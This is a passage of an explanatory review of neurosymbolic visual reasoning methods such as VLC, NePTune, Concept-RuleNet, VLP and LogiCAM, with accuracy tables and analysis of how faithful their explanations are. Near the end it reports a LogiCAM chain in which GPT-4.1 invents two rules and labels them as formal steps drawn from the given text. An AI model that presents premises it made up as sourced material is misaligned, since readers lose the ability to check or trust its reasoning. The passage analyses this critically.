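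A further task shows coloured squares, triangles and circles and asks whether all shapes of the same kind have the same colour. For each task, Chen and colleagues generated images with three, five and seven objects. (In the addition task, these are the numbers of digits in each row.) The rule stays the same as the images get more crowded, so a system that has learned the rule should cope. All designs used the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters. One version of this VLM was fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on 10,000 three-object images per task with their correct answers. In ViperGPT, GPT-4o wrote one program per task, and a separate detector located the objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs:

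| Design | Add 3 | Add 5 | Add 7 | XOR 3 | XOR 5 | XOR 7 | Shapes 3 | Shapes 5 | Shapes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 26.99 | 6.95 | 1.85 | 71.73 | 49.51 | 50.05 | 65.05 | 62.11 | 66.60 |
| VLM, fine-tuned | 79.65 | 2.53 | 1.35 | 99.83 | 46.55 | 51.95 | 99.97 | 64.28 | 57.76 |
| Prism | 50.22 | 46.21 | 30.69 | 51.06 | 50.19 | 50.53 | 58.30 | 55.06 | 56.35 |
| ViperGPT | 19.71 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 85.66 | 45.36 | 42.74 | 96.56 | 91.18 | 84.70 |
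| VLC | 54.62 | 57.79 | 52.06 | 97.37 | 72.78 | 60.31 | 95.97 | 89.97 | 92.21 |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on addition and XOR with three objects, beating VLC by 25 points on addition. With seven digits per row, its addition accuracy fell to 1.35%, while VLC's stayed between 52% and 58% throughout. Part of this drop may come from the difficulty of writing long numbers, since the fine-tuned model had never needed to produce a sum with more than four digits. This can't explain the drop on XOR, where the answer is always a single 0 or 1. The fine-tuned model's XOR accuracy fell from 99.83% to roughly chance, so it had evidently not learned the rule.

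ViperGPT narrowly beat VLC on three and five shapes but failed at addition. GPT-4o's addition program was correct, but the detector could not pick out the individual digits, so the program added the wrong numbers. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, CodeLlama-13B, to write the programs, those for addition and shapes were wrong, and accuracy on addition dropped to almost zero. ViperGPT was also slow, taking 2,106 seconds on the three-digit addition test compared with 202 for VLC, because it may call several networks many times per image.

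Prism is the closest comparison to VLC, because both used the same VLM with the same prompts for naming the concepts. On three-digit XOR, this VLM read every digit correctly in about 97% of the images, yet Prism answered only 51% of the questions correctly, so the language model was guessing. However, the prompt told it to output only "True" or "False", without explanation, and language models often do better on such problems when they can write out intermediate steps. The reasoner also had only 7 billion parameters, and a user who needed accuracy would choose a larger one. The result shows that a small language model can't be trusted to apply XOR without intermediate steps, but it is little evidence about language models that reason at length.

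### Right answers from wrong facts

Chen and colleagues also report concept accuracy, which is much lower than task accuracy on some tasks. With seven shapes, VLC answered 92.21% of the questions correctly, but its concept accuracy was 62.43%.

They give no formula for concept accuracy, but they note in their appendix that task accuracy can never be lower, because an image whose concepts are all correct always gets the right answer. This holds only if concept accuracy is the share of images whose concepts are all correct. One wrong colour among seven shapes then makes the whole image count as wrong, so 62.43% doesn't mean that the VLM got 38% of the colours and shapes wrong.

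The XOR figures fit this interpretation. The VLM read all seven digits correctly in 48.76% of the images. If its errors are independent, it misreads about one digit in ten. XOR depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the answer is still right when the number of errors is even. That would happen about 61% of the time, which is close to VLC's score of 60.31%.

The circuit never adds errors, so task accuracy minus concept accuracy is the share of images where VLC was right despite at least one wrong fact. The table's last column gives this as a share of all right answers. The "tuned" rows are for a VLM that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to name the concepts in three-object images.

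| Test with seven objects | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Right answers with a wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 52.06% | 52.06% | 0% |
| Addition, tuned | 53.07% | 53.07% | 0% |
| XOR | 48.76% | 60.31% | 19% |
| XOR, tuned | 74.90% | 83.77% | 11% |
| Shapes | 62.43% | 92.21% | 32% |
| Shapes, tuned | 85.75% | 97.37% | 12% |

The differences between the tasks come from their rules. A misread digit nearly always changes a sum, so a correct sum is good evidence that the VLM read both numbers correctly. A correct answer on the shape task is much weaker evidence, because the VLM can misread shapes without changing the answer. If the picture contains a red square and a blue square, the answer is "no" whatever the other five shapes look like, so the VLM can misread all five and still be right. A "yes" can also be right despite a mistake. If the only circle is red and the VLM reports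 it as blue, the answer stays the same because there is no other circle to compare it with.

So if VLC explained its answers on seven shapes by listing all the facts it used, about a third of its correct answers would come with at least one false statement. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the prompt doesn't tell the VLM what order to list the shapes in. If the scoring software compared the lists item by item, it would have marked a correct list in a different order as wrong.

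A shorter explanation would often avoid the problem. For a "no", it could cite only the two squares that clash. But the VLM may have wrongly detected that clash and missed a real one between two triangles. The explanation would then be false even though the answer is right, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens. XOR has no shorter explanation because the result depends on every digit. When VLC answers a seven-digit XOR problem correctly, about one in five explanations contains at least two misread digits.

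The explanations are still faithful, since VLC did compute its answers from these facts. But a user who checks only the answers would come to trust facts that are often wrong, and might use them for another task, such as sorting the shapes by colour. These errors are not reasoning shortcuts, because VLC's VLM never learns from the final answers, so its training doesn't reward wrong meanings that happen to produce right answers.

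The facts are also harder to check because VLC's VLM returns a list, such as "square, blue, triangle, red", without marking where each shape is. A reader can match the list to a picture with three shapes, but if there are seven, including several squares, it may be unclear which square the list describes.

### How far the comparison reaches

The results depend partly on the VLM. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with InternVL3.5 (8 billion parameters), VLC did far better on addition, at 78.70% with seven digits per row. But fine-tuning also held up much better on shapes. After training on three shapes, the VLM answered 97.67% of the questions about seven correctly, almost the same as VLC's 97.97%. On XOR, the fine-tuned VLM again fell to the level of guessing beyond three digits. Evidently, fine-tuning can sometimes carry over to more crowded images, but neither the user nor the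 developer would know in advance when it will.

Fine-tuning also worked fairly well when only the appearance of the digits changed. With each digit rotated by 10 degrees, the fine-tuned Qwen model added three-digit numbers correctly 63.57% of the time. VLC scored 39.35% with the original VLM and 72.45% with one tuned to name the digits. The tuned version is the fairer comparison for a fine-tuned model, although its tuning requires a label for every object instead of one answer per image.

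On the five-object images, the 32-billion-parameter VLM, the largest that Chen and colleagues tested, recognized concepts more accurately than the 3-billion-parameter version on all three tasks. But when the VLM had to answer directly, its accuracy on XOR stayed near 50% at every size. The experiment leaves open whether this is still true of the strongest models, which are much larger and can reason step by step.

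All three tasks are also very simple, and the researchers supplied the rules. To test whether a model could write the rules, Chen and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter language model to turn English descriptions into logical formulas. The formulas agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs for XOR, 45% for shapes and less than 1% for addition. These results seem to understate how well language models can do this step, because GPT-4o wrote correct programs for the same three rules in the ViperGPT part of the experiment. Real rules, with exceptions and vague terms, would be harder for any model.

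Chen and colleagues tested a more realistic task, in which the system chooses safe driving actions from dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no facts each. The original VLM did not get all 21 facts right in any image. After training on the facts, it got all 21 right in 37.33% of the images that resembled the training data. VLC was still the most accurate design after this training, but a complete list of its facts would contain an error for most images.

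### Programs that keep the uncertainty

NePTune, a successor to ViperGPT that Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, presented, tackles a weakness that ViperGPT shares with VLC. Both treat a recognized fact as certain, so one early mistake can ruin the answer. In NePTune, a language model still writes Python, but the program works with degrees of confidence. A detector first draws boxes around the objects. For each box, the program then asks a VLM a small question, such as "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?", and compares the VLM's scores for "Yes" and "No":

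s = e^(score for "Yes") / (e^(score for "Yes") + e^(score for "No"))

The result lies between 0 and 1. As in NS-CL, "and" takes the smaller of two values and counting adds the values up. "If A then B" takes the larger of 1 − A and B, and "for every" takes the smallest value among the objects. Suppose the question is whether every red sphere has a brown object behind it, and the program has these values for three objects:

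| Object | Is a red sphere | Has a brown object behind it | "If red sphere, then brown behind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.3, so the answer is probably "no", and object 3 is the reason. The second object hardly matters, because it is probably not a red sphere. A reader can look up the box around object 3 and check the two questions about it, which is easier than matching VLC's list to a crowded picture.

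On CLEVR, NePTune answered 92.65% of the questions correctly without training on the dataset, compared with 36.05% for ViperGPT and 90.25% for its own VLM, InternVL2.5, when asked directly. It gained the most on counting (12.5 points) and lost 6.67 points on comparing attributes. With Qwen2-VL as the VLM, the program lowered accuracy from 93.55% to 82.55%. Qwen2-VL was less reliable on the small questions, especially on whether two objects are the same size. Splitting a question into parts helps only if the model answers the parts better than the whole. Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured accuracy on the small questions in a separate test, so their results don't show how many of NePTune's correct answers relied on wrong facts.

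They also compared how often the programs GPT-4o wrote for each system ran without an error. On a test of finding the object a phrase describes, the rate was 98.66% for NePTune, 48.67% for ViperGPT and 23.02% for NAVER, which uses logic programs instead of Python. One likely reason for NAVER's low rate is that language models are trained on far more Python. Most of NePTune's remaining errors come from programs that run but combine the concepts in the wrong way. These programs raise no error message, so a user can notice the mistake only by reading the code.

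The same problem affects attempts to train the vision models inside these systems. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) builds on VisProg and uses a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the programs. Training starts with programs that call a vision model once and works up to programs with four such calls. The training set consists of programs that compiled. This filter removes broken code but lets through well-formed programs that answer a different question from the one asked.

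## Rules learned from example images

In the systems described so far, somebody supplied either the rules or a question for a program to answer. Often nobody can supply a rule. A specialist may recognize a basophil, a type of white blood cell, at a glance but struggle to write a test that software could run. If only labelled images are available, the system has to learn the rule from them. Of two recent systems that do this, Concept-RuleNet relies on a language model to assess which rules are plausible, while Vision-Language Programs searches for a rule that separates the examples.

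### Rules that sound plausible

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts images into classes, such as types of blood cell or land use. A VLM first receives training images from each class, 200 per class for blood cells and 50 for satellite images. The prompts, which appear in the extended version, *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), also include the class name and an instruction to list visual concepts related to it. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then uses the name and concepts to write "symbols", short phrases that could indicate the class, and joins up to three of them into a rule. For example, if "rows of closely spaced houses" and "houses are built on small lots" both apply, a satellite image shows a dense residential area.

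GPT-4o-mini also rates how likely the class is given the rule, choosing from five values between 0.1 and 0.95. The system keeps rules that score above 0.7. The rule about houses scores 0.95, but this is only the language model's estimate, and the procedure doesn't test the rule on labelled images.

In *Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026), a VLM proposes logical rules, a second component checks them against the images, and the failures go back to the VLM for another attempt. With only three training examples in the prompt, the system found valid Sudoku rules for grids made of small pictures.

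### A mixture of rules and direct prediction

To classify a new image, Concept-RuleNet uses a VLM to estimate the probability that each symbol is present, with the same yes-or-no scoring as NePTune. A rule gets the lowest probability among its symbols, and a class gets the score of its best rule. The system then mixes this score with the VLM's direct prediction for the class:

final score = (1 − λ) · direct score + λ · rule score

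In one example, the direct prediction gives the wrong cell type a slightly higher score, with 0.52 for eosinophil and 0.48 for basophil. The best basophil rule scores 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the value used for blood cells, basophil's combined score is 0.715, and eosinophil would need a rule score above 0.91 to beat it.

The rule therefore gives only part of the reason for the answer. The system can display the winning class's best rule even when the direct prediction decided the answer. A faithful explanation would have to show both scores and λ. On the UC-Merced satellite images, the VLM InstructBLIP alone was right 41.33% of the time. Accuracy was 57.33% with λ = 0.7 but only 48.00% with λ = 0.9, so the rules worked best when combined with a substantial contribution from the direct prediction, which people cannot interpret.

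Sinha and colleagues compared their system with Symbol-LLM, which creates symbols and rules from the class names without using images. These are the results with InstructBLIP, in percent:

| Dataset | VLM alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 11.55 | 13.56 | 18.09 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5.05 | 5.05 | 8.54 |
| UC-Merced (satellite) | 41.33 | 48.00 | 57.33 |
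| WHU (satellite) | 14.28 | 14.28 | 20.40 |
| iNaturalist (species groups) | 52.13 | 52.65 | 53.21 |

Across these datasets and three VLMs, Concept-RuleNet beat Symbol-LLM by about five points on average. But its best result on BloodMNIST was only 19.35%, where random guessing among the eight classes would get 12.5%. At that accuracy, a readable rule is of little use to a doctor. The VLMs are also small and dated.

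Results also depend heavily on which model checks the symbols. On DermaMNIST, Concept-RuleNet's accuracy was 48.74% with LLaVA-1.6 and 66.33% with a medical VLM. In the other five comparisons on the two medical datasets, the medical VLM lowered accuracy.

### Symbols that nobody can see

Sinha and colleagues argue for using images mainly because a language model working from a class name invents symbols. For basophils, Symbol-LLM produced "presence of an allergic stimulus". Basophils play a part in allergies, but a picture of a single cell doesn't show the stimulus. Sinha and colleagues report that their system reduces invented symbols by up to 50%.

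The Concept-RuleNet paper used InstructBLIP to estimate how likely each symbol was to be present in the training and test images. On the two satellite datasets, Symbol-LLM's symbols had an average estimated probability below 0.5, and Concept-RuleNet's were clearly more likely to be present. However, InstructBLIP did no better than guessing on blood cells, so its estimates about details of those cells are weak evidence, and the paper reports no check by people.

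Some examples in the extended version suggest that such a check is necessary. For lymphocytes, another type of blood cell, the VLM listed their distribution in the dermis, a layer of the skin, although the images show individual blood cells. The prompt had named the class, so the VLM could have answered from the name without using the picture. Under one resulting rule, a cell is a lymphocyte if it has "clear or lightly stained cytoplasm" and "lymphocyte characteristics are observed". This is nearly circular, because the second symbol repeats the original question. The measure of invented symbols cannot detect this problem, since pictures of lymphocytes do show lymphocyte characteristics.

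The images do help somewhat, though. When Sinha and colleagues added the visual concepts to each stage of rule-making in turn, accuracy on UC-Merced rose from 48.00% to 57.33%.

### A search for a rule that fits

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) presents VLP, a method for solving image puzzles with a hidden rule. A typical puzzle has six positive images, which satisfy the rule, and six negative images, which don't. VLP tests every candidate rule on these examples.

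A VLM first receives all the images and proposes a vocabulary, for instance ten objects, five properties and ten actions. It then takes the images one at a time and records which of these concepts it finds. A search algorithm builds programs from the concepts and a fixed set of functions, such as "exists", "and", "or" and "not", and runs each program on the recorded facts. After ten seconds, it returns the program that classifies the most examples correctly.

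If several programs tie, VLP chooses the most probable one. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, which favours short programs. Concepts that are typical of the positive images get more weight:

weight = (share of positive images with the concept) × (share of its occurrences that are in positive images)

A concept found in all six positive images and two negative ones has a weight of 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. One found in three of the six positive images and no negative ones has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

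For a puzzle whose positive images show things like doughnuts, coins and wheels, VLP found this program:

(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)

It lists the objects in the image with their properties and answers "yes" if at least one is round, which is the intended rule. When prompted to state the rule directly, the same VLM gave one about abundance and misclassified a test image.

Wüst and colleagues compared VLP with direct prompting on five datasets. They also gave the VLM the facts that VLP had recorded and had it find the rule from those. The table shows average accuracy on new images in percent, where guessing would give 50:

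| VLM | Direct prompting | VLM reasons from recorded facts | VLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4 | 56.6 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 | 56.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4 | 56.0 | 68.9 |

The middle column is the most informative, because it uses the same kind of recorded facts as VLP. The improvement must come mainly from the search, since the facts alone didn't help. (Qwen3-VL's figure in that column is unreliable, as the model failed to finish in over 60% of cases.)

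The averages combine very different results. On CLEVR-Hans3, which has drawn scenes like CLEVR's, VLP raised accuracy from 50% or less to between 66% and 86%. On Bongard-RWR, it reached only 49% to 58%, so the neat program for the puzzle about round objects is not typical of that dataset. On Bongard-OpenWorld, two of the five models did better without VLP, which Wüst and colleagues attribute to labelling errors. For example, in one puzzle about gift boxes with pink ribbons, both test images show white ribbons. They add that VLP finds rules that fit even the mislabelled examples, whereas a VLM's looser description can still work despite them.

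GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 78.5% on COCOLogic, a set of logical puzzles about photographs, and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. With VLP, a version of GPT-5 without reasoning scored 81.8% and 68.3% and produced far less text. Each score comes from a single run, and the CLEVR-Hans3 test has only 60 images, so the difference on that test is two images.

### What labelled concepts cost

Concept-RuleNet and VLP get their concepts from pretrained VLMs, so nobody has to label the objects in each image. Where such models recognize too little, developers can train a network on labelled concepts. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, measured how many labels this takes. They trained a network on 70,000 CLEVR images, but provided the objects' properties and positions for only some of them. A rule learner called Popper then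 looked for rules in the network's output:

| Labelled images | Shape correct | Colour correct | Size correct | Hardest rule that Popper could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | 71% | 22% | 88% | contains a yellow sphere |
| 17,500 (25%) | 84% | 82% | 98% | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere |
| 52,500 (75%) | 89% | 89% | 98% | blue sphere in front of a yellow cube |

In the first row, Popper learned a rule about yellow spheres even though the network it learned from got nearly four out of five colours wrong. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shape information was sufficient. But the word "yellow" in that rule would still mislead a reader about what the network labels as yellow.

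In the test with 15% of the labels, the network got 79% of the colours right, yet Popper achieved a perfect score on three rules, including one about a large red sphere. If the score measured how well the rule classifies images from the network's output, the wrong colours should have lowered it. The score probably shows that Popper found the right rule, in which case anyone who applies that rule to new images still has to deal with the colour errors.

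The amount of labelling needed also depends on the network and the kind of label. NS-VQA's scene parser did well after training on only 4,000 images, but its labels included object outlines.

Rules that combine several concepts are especially difficult. In a test with images of skin lesions, one rule required both a diagnosis of melanoma and a location on the back. Two of the rule learners mastered it when given the true facts but nearly always failed when given the networks' output, mainly because the networks were poor at identifying the body part.

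*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) presents a method that uses no concept labels and invents concepts as needed. Doing without labels saves work during training, but someone then has to examine the images to find out what an invented concept means.

### Many rules for the same twelve images

VLP's answer always comes from its program, so the program is a faithful explanation of that answer. It may still be the wrong rule for the images. In one puzzle, the positive images show people carrying surfboards, and the negative ones show other scenes such as surfing or standing near a board. From 20 examples, VLP with InternVL3-14B learned this program:

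(exists_action (get_actions IMG) holding)

The program answers "yes" if anybody is holding anything. It classified all or nearly all of the examples correctly, but it would also accept a surfer on the beach who is holding a cup of coffee. The rule is at fault even if the concept "holding" is perfectly accurate, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the fault would be in the grounding.

A rough count shows why this happens. Ten objects, five properties and ten actions allow 175 simple tests, such as "there is a surfboard" or "somebody is holding a surfboard". Joining two different tests with "and" or "or" gives 30,450 rules. Twelve images can be divided into "yes" and "no" in only 4,096 ways, which means that many rules must give the same answers for all twelve. Accidental fits are therefore likely, though the count doesn't prove that several rules fit every puzzle. When "holding" and "holding a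 surfboard" both fit, VLP favours "holding" because it is the shorter program.

Longer rules can also fit the examples by coincidence. The hidden rule of one CLEVR-Hans3 task is "small metal cube and small metal sphere". With Qwen3-VL, VLP instead found "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder", meaning the image contains both a red object and a gold metal cylinder, or neither. This rule is easy to read, but it doesn't include the cube or the sphere. Wüst and colleagues note that it still fits all but one of the examples.

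*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a puzzle where even the intended rule is unclear, because a red box could turn blue either when extended lines go through it or when they merely touch it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that when AI models found a working rule for an abstract grid puzzle, the rule was unintended in about 30% of cases with text input and 27% with images. For puzzles about which object is on top in a three-dimensional arrangement, the share with text input was 71%, and many rules relied on simpler cues such as density. These models stated their rules in words, so the rate for VLP may differ.

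Wüst and colleagues concede that VLP is "not entirely free from shortcut learning". They blame the puzzles, which contain ambiguous concepts and too few hard negatives (negative images that closely resemble the positive ones). They add that more examples help. With 100 images of the surfboard task, the program with InternVL3-14B became "holding a surfboard or standing with a surfboard". This is closer to the intended rule, but "standing with a surfboard" could still match people who stand beside a board without carrying it.

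They also reply that users can read a bad rule and correct it. After they removed "red" and "gold" from Qwen3-VL's vocabulary, accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose by 13.3%. They also noticed that the InternVL3 models often failed to record the size of objects. When they added questions about size, one model reached 96%. These are real advantages over a network that nobody can read. But the researchers knew the hidden rules, whereas a user trying to discover an unknown rule can't be sure that red and gold are irrelevant.

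Testing on new images can show whether a program relies on a misleading pattern only if those images break the pattern. CLEVR-Hans3 deliberately includes such a pattern in its training and validation images but not in its test images. Wüst and colleagues used the validation images as their test set, which they say turns the task into an ordinary one. A program that relied on the pattern would therefore lose no accuracy. Neither they nor Sinha and colleagues report a test on altered images, such as a beach scene with the surfboard replaced by a towel.

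*RuleForge* (2026) trains a VLM to write programs that could supply such tests. Given a rule, the program constructs scenes that satisfy it and scenes that violate it, while varying the other properties. These scenes could quickly expose the rule about red objects and gold cylinders. For photographs, *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) provides a benchmark with hard negatives and applies VLP to it, allowing 300 seconds for the search instead of ten. The search can consider more complicated programs in that time, but it also has more chances to find one that fits by accident, so the hard negatives matter more than the extra time.

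## Logical chains over an image and a text: MuSLR and LogiCAM

VLP runs its learned rule as a program. A VLM can also be given rules as text and apply them to an image by writing out the steps. *MuSLR* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability and introduces LogiCAM, a method that makes a VLM write its steps more systematically. The steps resemble an executed derivation, with premises, conclusions and named logical rules, but no executor produces or checks them.

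### A driver at some roadworks

In the paper's main example, the image shows a street with roadworks and the text gives three traffic rules. The question is whether the statement "The driver should change lanes now" is true, false or unknown. Xu and colleagues supply a reference chain. Here it is with one inference per line, using their letters and an arrow for "if ... then":

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
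|---|---|---|
| 1 | If driving straight is allowed (A), there is no road construction (B): A → B | text |
| 2 | There is road construction: not B | image |
| 3 | Driving straight is not allowed: not A | lines 1 and 2, modus tollens |
| 4 | On a road without a parking sign (D), the driver should go straight (A) or must change lanes (C): D → (A or C) | text |
| 5 | The road has no parking sign: D | image |
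| 6 | A or C | lines 4 and 5, modus ponens |
| 7 | The driver must change lanes: C | lines 3 and 6, disjunctive syllogism |
| 8 | On a two-way road with one lane per direction (F), a driver who must change lanes must first let vehicles in the opposing lane pass (E): F → (C → E) | text |
| 9 | It is a two-way road with one lane per direction: F | image |
| 10 | C → E | lines 8 and 9, modus ponens |
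| 11 | The driver must let vehicles in the opposing lane pass first: E | lines 7 and 10, modus ponens |
| 12 | "The driver should change lanes now" is false | line 11, no rule named |

Modus ponens infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. Modus tollens infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". Disjunctive syllogism infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P". The chain needs the text for the rules and the image for the facts about this particular road.

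Lines 1 to 11 are formally valid, but the letter A changes meaning. It stands for "driving straight is allowed" in line 1 and "the driver should go straight" in line 4. If the second statement had its own letter, line 7 would need the further premise that a driver should go straight only if this is allowed. Most people would accept that premise, so leaving it out does little harm.

The gap before line 12 is more serious. A driver who must let other vehicles pass has to delay the lane change only if a vehicle is coming, and none of the lines include that fact. If the opposing lane is empty, the answer could well be "true", since line 7 requires a lane change. A valid ending would need a fact from the image (a vehicle is approaching in the opposing lane) and a rule (a driver who must wait for an approaching vehicle should not change lanes yet). A reader who checked every listed fact against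 the image would have no reason to look for an oncoming car, although the answer depends on it.

Xu and colleagues allow such gaps on purpose. When the formal rules aren't enough to derive the conclusion, they add a common-sense step to the reference chain but leave it out of the text given to the model. A system that accepted only what strictly follows from its premises would therefore sometimes have to answer "unknown", which would be scored as wrong.

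### Building 1,093 questions

The images come from seven sources, including collections of photographs, scanned documents and traffic reports. GPT-4o listed the visual details of each image. Logic experts arranged 35 basic rules, such as modus ponens, into chains of two to nine steps, which gave 976 combinations. These chains contained only letters, so the researchers retrieved text related to the image to fill them in. For example, "if A then B" might become a rule about blowing out candles and celebrating a birthday. Templates then turned the conclusion into a question about whether a statement is true, false or unknown, or about which of four statements fits best.

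The chains use three kinds of logic. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", as in the traffic example. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", as in the door's rule about any person p and any name n. Non-monotonic logic works with defaults such as "couriers normally wear a uniform", and new information can overturn the conclusions drawn from them.

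Software cut the 1,956 draft questions to 1,464 by removing those with repetitive steps and those with a step that a plausibility model rated as unlikely. Three trained annotators then reviewed each remaining question, checking that GPT-4o's visual details were accurate and that the text and the question were realistic, and kept 1,093. Neither check tested whether the answer follows from the premises. Experts verified this for the patterns written with letters, but the traffic example shows that a valid pattern can become invalid when real sentences replace the letters.

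### Scores by model, logic and depth

Seven VLMs received three worked examples and wrote out their reasoning before answering:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.84% |
| InternVL3-8B | 45.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.63% |
| GPT-4o | 38.93% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 35.59% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.49% |

Random guessing gets a third of the true/false/unknown questions right and a quarter of the others, so the last three models were hardly better than chance. All seven models are now old, and current systems may score much higher, but nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In February 2026, *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* still cited GPT-4.1's 46.8% as the frontier result.

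Average accuracy was 46.09% on non-monotonic logic, 42.77% on propositional logic and 37.04% on first-order logic. Xu and colleagues attribute this order to how strict each logic is. However, the paper's scores by subject area are consistent with totals of about 640 propositional, 400 non-monotonic and fewer than 50 first-order questions. With so few first-order questions, a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

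As chains lengthened from two or three steps to eight or nine, accuracy fell by 16% for GPT-4.1 and by 20% for Claude. It fell by only 3% to 4% for GPT-4o and LLaVA, which were already less accurate on the short chains.

### How LogiCAM writes a chain

LogiCAM runs a loop in which GPT-4.1 performs every step. The model first selects a rule from the text and searches the image for the facts that rule needs. It then checks whether a formal inference rule, such as modus tollens, applies to the selected rule and facts. If one does, the model uses it to draw a conclusion. Otherwise it falls back on common sense, which Xu and colleagues call a heuristic. Finally, the model checks whether the conclusion answers the question. If not, it adds the conclusion to the text and repeats the loop.

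In the traffic example, LogiCAM's first pass involves selecting the rule about construction, finding the roadworks in the image and concluding that driving straight is not allowed. This conclusion is insufficient at the final check because the driver might have other options, such as parking, so LogiCAM starts a second pass. If the loop reaches its limit without an answer, LogiCAM returns "unknown", or fails the question if it is multiple-choice.

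With this loop, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 46.84% to 60.97%, a gain of 14.13 percentage points (written as "14.13%" in the paper). The paper also reports gains of 48.93% on first-order logic, 31.93% on propositional logic and 26.17% on non-monotonic logic, and argues that LogiCAM helps more as the logic gets harder. These three figures are relative to GPT-4.1's starting scores. In percentage points, the gain was between 13 and 15 for each kind of logic. First-order logic has the largest relative gain only because GPT-4.1 started lowest there, at about 29%, and a gain of 14 points on that set is roughly seven questions.

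Xu and colleagues also removed one part of LogiCAM at a time. Accuracy fell by 5.14 points without the formal rules, by 3.45 without the heuristics and by 3.27 without the selection of premises. Even without the formal rules, LogiCAM scored about nine points higher than plain GPT-4.1, so much of the improvement seems to come from working in short passes and checking the image again in each one.

LogiCAM's written steps improved very little on GPT-4.1's by the paper's measures. ROUGE-L, which counts wording shared with the reference chain, was 0.170 for LogiCAM and 0.166 for GPT-4.1. BERTScore, which compares meaning, was 0.835 and 0.833, respectively. Claude scored highest on ROSCOE, which rates the coherence and factual support of the steps, even though it had the fewest correct answers. None of these measures checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

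### Two rules from nowhere

The paper's one complete LogiCAM chain shows why such a test matters. The photograph shows a lizard on grass, and the question is whether the lizard detects a predator. Four of the rules in the text matter here:

- The lizard is not on the grass, or it is searching for food.
- If it is observing its surroundings, it is likely shedding its skin or preparing to move.
- If it is likely to move, the environment is good.
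- If it detects a predator, the environment is not good.

LogiCAM begins sensibly, inferring that the lizard is searching for food because it is on the grass. From this it infers, by common sense, that the lizard is observing its surroundings, and therefore that it is shedding its skin or preparing to move. The photograph shows no shedding, so LogiCAM infers that the lizard is preparing to move. It then applies the rules that a lizard preparing to move perceives a threat and that a lizard which detects no predator perceives no threat. It concludes that the lizard detects a predator, which Xu and colleagues present as the correct answer.

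The printed text contains neither of these last two rules, and the rules it does contain lead to the opposite answer. If the lizard is preparing to move, it is presumably likely to move, so the environment is good. By modus tollens on the fourth rule, the lizard does not detect a predator.

The printed text may be incomplete, but adding LogiCAM's two rules to it would make the premises contradict each other in this case. LogiCAM labels both steps as formal reasoning, and each is a valid inference from its own premises. But the labels make the chain look stricter than it is, because a reader would assume the two rules came from the text, when GPT-4.1 supplied them. A simple program could catch this by checking that every rule attributed to the text appears in it.

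### Does describing an image lose too much?

Xu and colleagues decided against a separate solver for LogiCAM. Theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions from formal statements, accept only text, so the image must first be described in words. They argue that this inevitably loses information. A VLM that writes its own logical chain can use the image at every step.

To support this, they gave GPT-4.1's descriptions of the images to Logic-LM, a method in which a language model translates text into formal statements and a solver draws the conclusion. This combination scored 35.14% on propositional logic and 32.65% on first-order logic, compared with 60.44% and 42.55% for LogiCAM. It was clearly worse than GPT-4.1 alone on propositional logic (about 46%) and slightly better on first-order logic (about 29%).

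But the descriptions are only one possible cause of the low scores. The language model may have mistranslated the text, or the solver may have lacked a common-sense step that the benchmark leaves out on purpose. Xu and colleagues don't report how many failures came from each, so the experiment can't show that the lost information caused the low scores.

Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, tested the loss more directly. They gave five models physics and geometry problems in several forms. In one, the model received the diagram. In another, it first described the diagram without knowing the question and then answered from its description alone. In a third, it answered from a description that a person had written. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

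| Model | Physics, diagram | Physics, own description | Physics, human description | Geometry, diagram | Geometry, own description | Geometry, human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 44.0 | 55.9 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 39.2 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 35.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26.2 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 28.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 27.0 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 30.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
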